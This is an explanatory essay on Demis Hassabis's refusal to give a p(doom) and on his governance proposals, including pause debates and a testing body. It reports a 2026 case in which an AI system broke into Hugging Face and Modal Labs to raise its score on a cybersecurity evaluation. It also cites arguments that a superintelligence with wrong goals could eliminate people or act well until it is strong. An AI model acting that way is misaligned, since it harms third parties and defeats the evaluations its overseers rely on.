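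There are better reasons to forecast AGI but not catastrophe. Forecasters can extrapolate progress towards AGI from test scores and computing budgets, but they have no comparable data for human extinction. People will also be able to check the AGI forecast in 2030. To avoid vague predictions, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock recommends defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction.

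The risk also depends on how people respond to it. After giving his estimate of one in three, Turner added, "It depends on what we do next." If a high estimate frightened governments into acting, their actions might make the estimate wrong. A forecaster can avoid this problem by stating what the estimate assumes, for example that companies carry on as they are, but few published estimates include such a condition.

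Still, these are differences of degree. Nobody can measure whether AGI needs new ideas either, yet Hassabis gave that 50/50 odds. If giving a number required knowing the mechanism, he could not justify his forecast either.

He may have been wary of how a number would sound. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety alarm. It compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe just before takeoff. People would have quoted a figure from the head of Google DeepMind for years and asked why he was still building the technology. This is a guess about his motives, and his stated reason may well be the real one.

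### Whether rough numbers are worth having

"Non-negligible" could mean 0.5% or 30%, and people should behave very differently in the two cases. The word puts much less pressure on anyone to act than a figure like 30% would. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) imagines believing that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. He doubts that he could then look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

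Gowers also relays a calculation in favour of mathematicians working on AI safety. If they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million. The calculation requires an estimate of how much the work would reduce the risk, rather than a p(doom), and that estimate is at least as hard to make. Gowers is too uncertain about the total risk to argue for any particular view of it.

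The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Shendruk quotes their argument that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. She contrasts these estimates with rain forecasts, which are based on physics and long records, and with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from a century of aviation data. She doesn't think averaging the estimates helps, because combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number.

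One reply is that researchers can gather evidence about the risk even without past extinctions to study. They can test whether models deceive their users or help people make weapons, and the results should move an estimate up or down even if nobody knows where it ought to start. Another reply is that governments cannot wait for a reliable figure, because doing nothing also relies on a guess about the size of the risk. A sceptic can answer that governments should then choose measures that make sense whether the risk is large or small, which is good advice when such measures exist.

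The Automatic AI Risks Outlook tries to give forecasters a track record by also predicting smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe and score. It is difficult to extrapolate from these to the largest disasters, because a forecaster could predict ordinary accidents very well and still miss a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to do otherwise.

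People also drop the conditions attached to a number when they repeat it. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's estimate correctly, as a risk over the next decade, but a few lines later restates it as a risk by 2030. Even an accurate number can leave out what matters. Harford retells a story about a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered that the demand might be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government cannot tell from a p(doom) of 10% whether to guard against engineered diseases or runaway agents.

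Some simple arithmetic helps to show when the number matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a delay in AI development would cut its probability, *p*, by a tenth. The expected benefit of the delay is:

0.1 × *p* × 1,000 = 100*p*

A delay that loses 5 units is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5%, while one that loses 0.5 units is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5%. For someone who honestly puts *p* between 1% and 25%, the benefit of delay is between 1 and 25 units. The 0.5-unit delay is worthwhile anywhere in that range, so there is no need to argue about the exact figure. The 5-unit delay is a bad choice at 1% and a very good one at 25%, so the decision depends on the figure. Given the other assumptions, anyone who turns down the 5-unit delay is acting as if the risk were below 5%, even if they refuse to name a number.

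The assumption that delay cuts the risk by a tenth is a guess. If it cuts the risk by only a hundredth, the two thresholds rise to 50% and 5%. The delay with the 50% threshold is then not worth it anywhere in the range, and whether the other is worth it depends on the exact risk. People argue far more about p(doom) than about how much a given measure would reduce it, though whether the measure is worth taking depends on both.

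Hassabis probably thinks that delaying AI would be harmful. He told Fridman that, given climate change, ageing and scarce resources, he would be "really worried for humanity" if something like AI were not on the way. But the more harm a delay would do, the more the decision whether to delay depends on the probability of catastrophe, which he declines to give.

### Acting on an unmeasured risk

In May 2023 Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Royle names Ibrahim, Altman and Amodei among the other signatories. The statement contains no probability, so signing it is consistent with refusing to give one. But it roughly compares the risk to those of pandemics and nuclear war, and it goes further than calling the risk "non-zero",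 since many non-zero risks are not global priorities.

His more recent proposals also require some judgement of how large the risks are. In July 2026 he called for a watchdog that could coordinate a slowdown if dangers mounted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In October he said he wanted a certification process "proportionate with the risks as we see it", The News International reported. The people running it could use test results instead of a p(doom), which would fit his view that research should define the risks. They would still have to decide how bad a result must be to justify a delay, and how long the delay should last.

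## Cautious optimism and international cooperation as policy

Hassabis declined to give a p(doom) on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025, but said in the same answer that with so much unknown and "huge stakes both ways", the only rational approach was to "proceed with cautious optimism". He meant continuing to develop AI for its benefits while studying and reducing its risks. He thought research on the risks probably needed ten times the current effort, but did not say who should pay for it.

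To get from uncertainty and high stakes to a policy of cautious optimism, Hassabis also needs the premise that waiting is dangerous. Without it, someone who knew equally little could decide to wait until researchers knew more, because extinction is permanent, while a delayed cure still helps those who live to receive it. Hassabis supplied the premise when he said he would worry more about humanity without AI.

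That is a good reason to want AI, but a weaker reason to want AGI soon, because specialised systems can also help with problems like climate change and ageing. Hassabis made this point at Stanford in May 2026, in a conversation that McDowell published. He said that, ideally, scientists would have built AGI in a research facility, and it might have arrived ten years later. Meanwhile, they would have used parts of the work for tools like AlphaFold, so people would not have had to wait for the benefits.

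### A CERN for the final steps

Fridman asked whether states would start something like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Hassabis hoped not and said it would be very dangerous. He preferred the model of CERN, the particle physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly and that publishes its results. Under that model, the world's best researchers would work together carefully to complete the last steps to AGI before anyone deployed it. According to the Chinese writer 萧良善 in *DeepMind往事*, however, Hassabis had earlier helped win Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind by presenting it as a Manhattan Project.

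CERN is an awkward precedent because countries share it easily. Nobody expects discoveries in particle physics to help win a war or dominate a market, whereas AGI might do both. Companies would have to hand over their work when it was most valuable, and they would first have to agree that the final steps towards AGI had begun. At Davos in January 2026, Minton Beddoes told Hassabis and Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". Hassabis had already conceded to Fridman that the geopolitical climate made cooperation difficult.

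His other suggestions in 2025 were more modest. He said that dealing with misuse might require some basic standards, agreed at least between the US and China. The two countries can make narrow agreements, as they did in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But that agreement probably didn't require either side to give up anything it wanted, whereas limits on commercial models would.

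Hassabis also said he was on good terms with nearly all the leaders of rival labs, and that open communication between them would matter more as the situation grew more serious. By May 2026 he was discussing possible safety measures with them, though he gave Axios no details. He told Fridman that the transition would probably need new governance structures and institutions, but he was thinking mainly about how to share the wealth AI creates rather than how to control the technology.

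These ideas are still more definite than what he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. He said then that AI should "belong to humanity", and described a fragmented world that could not cooperate even on climate change. He hoped abundance might make countries less competitive, but doubted it would be enough, because some people also want power over others. The abundance would also come too late, because AGI is supposed to produce it and the cooperation has to come before AGI.

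In October 2023 Hassabis told *The Guardian* that the world could start with a body like the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. An AI safety research centre modelled on CERN could follow, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the IAEA, the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors could probably find the huge data centres that train frontier models, but a finished model is much harder to track because anyone with the file can copy it.

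### Who gets access

Hassabis described keeping powerful systems from bad actors while letting good ones build on them as an unsolved problem, and easy copying is a large part of it. If a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training, scientists anywhere can study and adapt the model without asking permission. But a terrorist group can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the lab cannot take it back. If the lab keeps the weights and sells access, it can watch for misuse and close accounts. But then outsiders cannot freely examine or change the model, and a few companies decide who counts as a good actor.

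A lab can compromise by limiting access to its models' riskiest capabilities to people it has vetted. This works until someone publishes an open model that is just as capable. In July 2026 Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking capabilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats.

Hassabis published his most detailed proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that month. It called on the US to create a Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Labs would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass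 them before its maker could deploy it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, but only "Frontier-class" ones, and the body would keep updating that threshold as AI improved. If the threshold rises with the state of the art, a model dangerous enough to need testing in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, although it would be no less useful to a terrorist. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would prevent this, but would require testing many more models. Even that would not stop people from downloading a model published abroad.

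The body is attractive mainly because it could change the labs' incentives. At Stanford, Hassabis described the race as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. Suppose two labs each score 3 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it scores 4 and the careful lab scores 1. Each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. Now suppose a lab that rushes fails the test and loses American sales worth 2. Rushing alone then scores 2 and rushing together scores 0, so each lab does better by being careful. This penalty exists only if the test is mandatory, and it deters only labs that need the American market.

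Industry analysts were divided. *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) quotes a Gartner analyst who thought self-regulation unworkable because companies must put their shareholders first. Another, from Greyhound Research, expected other countries to distrust tests that Washington ran with national security in mind. A supporter pointed to the institute that American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident to review one another's plants, which is a better precedent than FINRA. It is encouraging, but those operators had already had an accident and were not racing to build a new kind of reactor.

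### Stop, or go faster

Hassabis's discussion of risk with Fridman suggests that he stands between those who would halt AI and those who would speed it up, though he did not mention either camp in that discussion.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for an international treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence with present methods. They argue that engineers cannot be sure what goals a modern AI ends up with, because they grow it through training instead of designing it. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have both the reason and the means to get rid of people. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

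Hassabis has a partial answer. He agrees that the field is moving faster than its understanding, and he wants rigorous work on the last steps. But in a Davos conversation released by the World Economic Forum, he also said he was "sure" we would solve the technical problem with enough time and the best minds collaborating. That confidence is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows how controllable these systems will be. The scientific method also doesn't answer the objection about a fatal first failure, since people learn most from experiments when they can survive the failures.

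His tests before release might also come too late, because a sufficiently capable system could do damage while its makers were still testing it. In 2026 an AI system autonomously broke into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to raise its score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that fears of catastrophe are overblown. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that if AI development slowed, people would die whom AI could have saved. He argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest danger was that China would dominate AI globally.

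The argument that delaying AGI would lead to more deaths is strong, and Hassabis's hope of curing all disease strengthens it. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But the delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would lower that threshold. Hassabis rightly replies that the benefits will come only if people build AGI safely, but this doesn't show how long a delay would be worthwhile.

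His answer on China is weaker. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reports him saying that Chinese technology was only months behind. A 30-day review would use up part of that lead, and a long slowdown by American labs alone could erase it. He accepts this, which is why he keeps returning to international agreement. An accelerationist can reply that no agreement is in sight, but being first has little value if nobody can control what the winner builds.

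### Caution from a competitor

Critics also say that Hassabis urges caution while taking part in the AI race. At Davos he said a slightly slower pace might be good for society, but earlier in the same conversation he had said, with evident satisfaction, that Google was getting used to shipping its models "more and more quickly". Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) credits him with making OpenAI declare a "code red".

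Google's conduct in 2025 gives the charge more substance. That February, the company dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis announced the change in a post he wrote with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that a global competition for AI leadership was under way, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should cooperate to support national security. The new principles kept a commitment to human oversight and international law but removed the list of uses Google would not pursue. This doesn't strictly contradict what he told Fridman five months later about the danger of a new Manhattan Project, but every country in an arms race thinks its own side should lead.

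In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a lab reports a model's abilities and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other labs had promised to be open about such testing. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, which critics called thin. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google answered that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

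Google's second reply is better than its first. Within days of the launch, anyone with the free Gemini app could use the model, and calling it experimental did not make it safer. Releasing it this way was close to the live testing on the public that Hassabis warned against in 2022. The dispute shows only that the public had to wait for the evidence, not that the model was dangerous or that Google failed to test it.

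Hassabis defends working at the frontier by arguing that people there can influence where the technology goes. He told Fridman in 2022 that he hoped DeepMind would be in the vanguard for this reason. In 2025 he said that most people who really believe in AGI's mission, himself included, work at the frontier to help "steward that technology safely into the world". He also thought "winning" was the wrong way to look at this work.

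Hassabis's position let him brief the Trump administration, European officials and other lab leaders before he published his plan for a Standards Body, which few outside critics could have done. But his rivals can also say that they joined the race to make it safer. Sam Altman proposed the lab that became OpenAI to Musk in 2015 partly because he wanted someone other than Google to reach advanced AI first. If every founder reasons this way, the race gets more crowded. The defence would be more convincing if Hassabis could point to a release that Google had delayed, at a real disadvantage to itself, because he insisted.

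### Slowing down together

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused. "I think so," he said. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the answer from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis added that a pause was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. Wright objected that this was easy to say, because nobody expects all the others to agree.

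The answer was consistent with his earlier position. In 2023 he refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, because China would not join and nobody could monitor compliance. He also argued that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so far more people could build dangerous systems when it ended. That problem remains even if every country joins, unless the pause also covers chips.

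Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described Hassabis and Amodei's message as one of helplessness. When Minton Beddoes told Amodei that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that if the US stopped selling advanced chips to China, he and Hassabis could work out the rest between them. This plan is more definite than a global CERN, but it gives China a reason to distrust any later offer of cooperation. Hassabis found some comfort in shortages of memory chips and other parts. "It may be a good thing that it's not as fast," he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

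Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, so a company can stop alone when it is frightened enough. In July 2026, employees of several rival labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that the statement urged Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not yet ask any company to do so.

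OpenAI's leaders went further in November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development and suggested measuring them by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and a lower score is better. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up.

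Hassabis's Standards Body would test for particular dangers, whereas these limits would cap general ability. A cap could guard against dangers that nobody thought to test for, but perplexity does not show whether a model can help make a weapon. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

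Governments have adopted parts of what Hassabis wants, though not necessarily because he asked. The United Nations voted in August 2025 to create an independent scientific panel on AI, which resembles his IPCC proposal. In the US, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days' access to top models before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Hassabis proposed the same period in his essay a month later.

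Google also joined the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Google and five other companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. In his essay, Hassabis had also called for outside auditors, but he wanted them to work alongside a permanent body with its own tests and, eventually, the power to keep a model off the American market. He had hoped it would be operating before the end of the year, but by early December it did not exist. Nor was there a CERN for AGI or any known agreement between the US and China on safety standards for frontier models.
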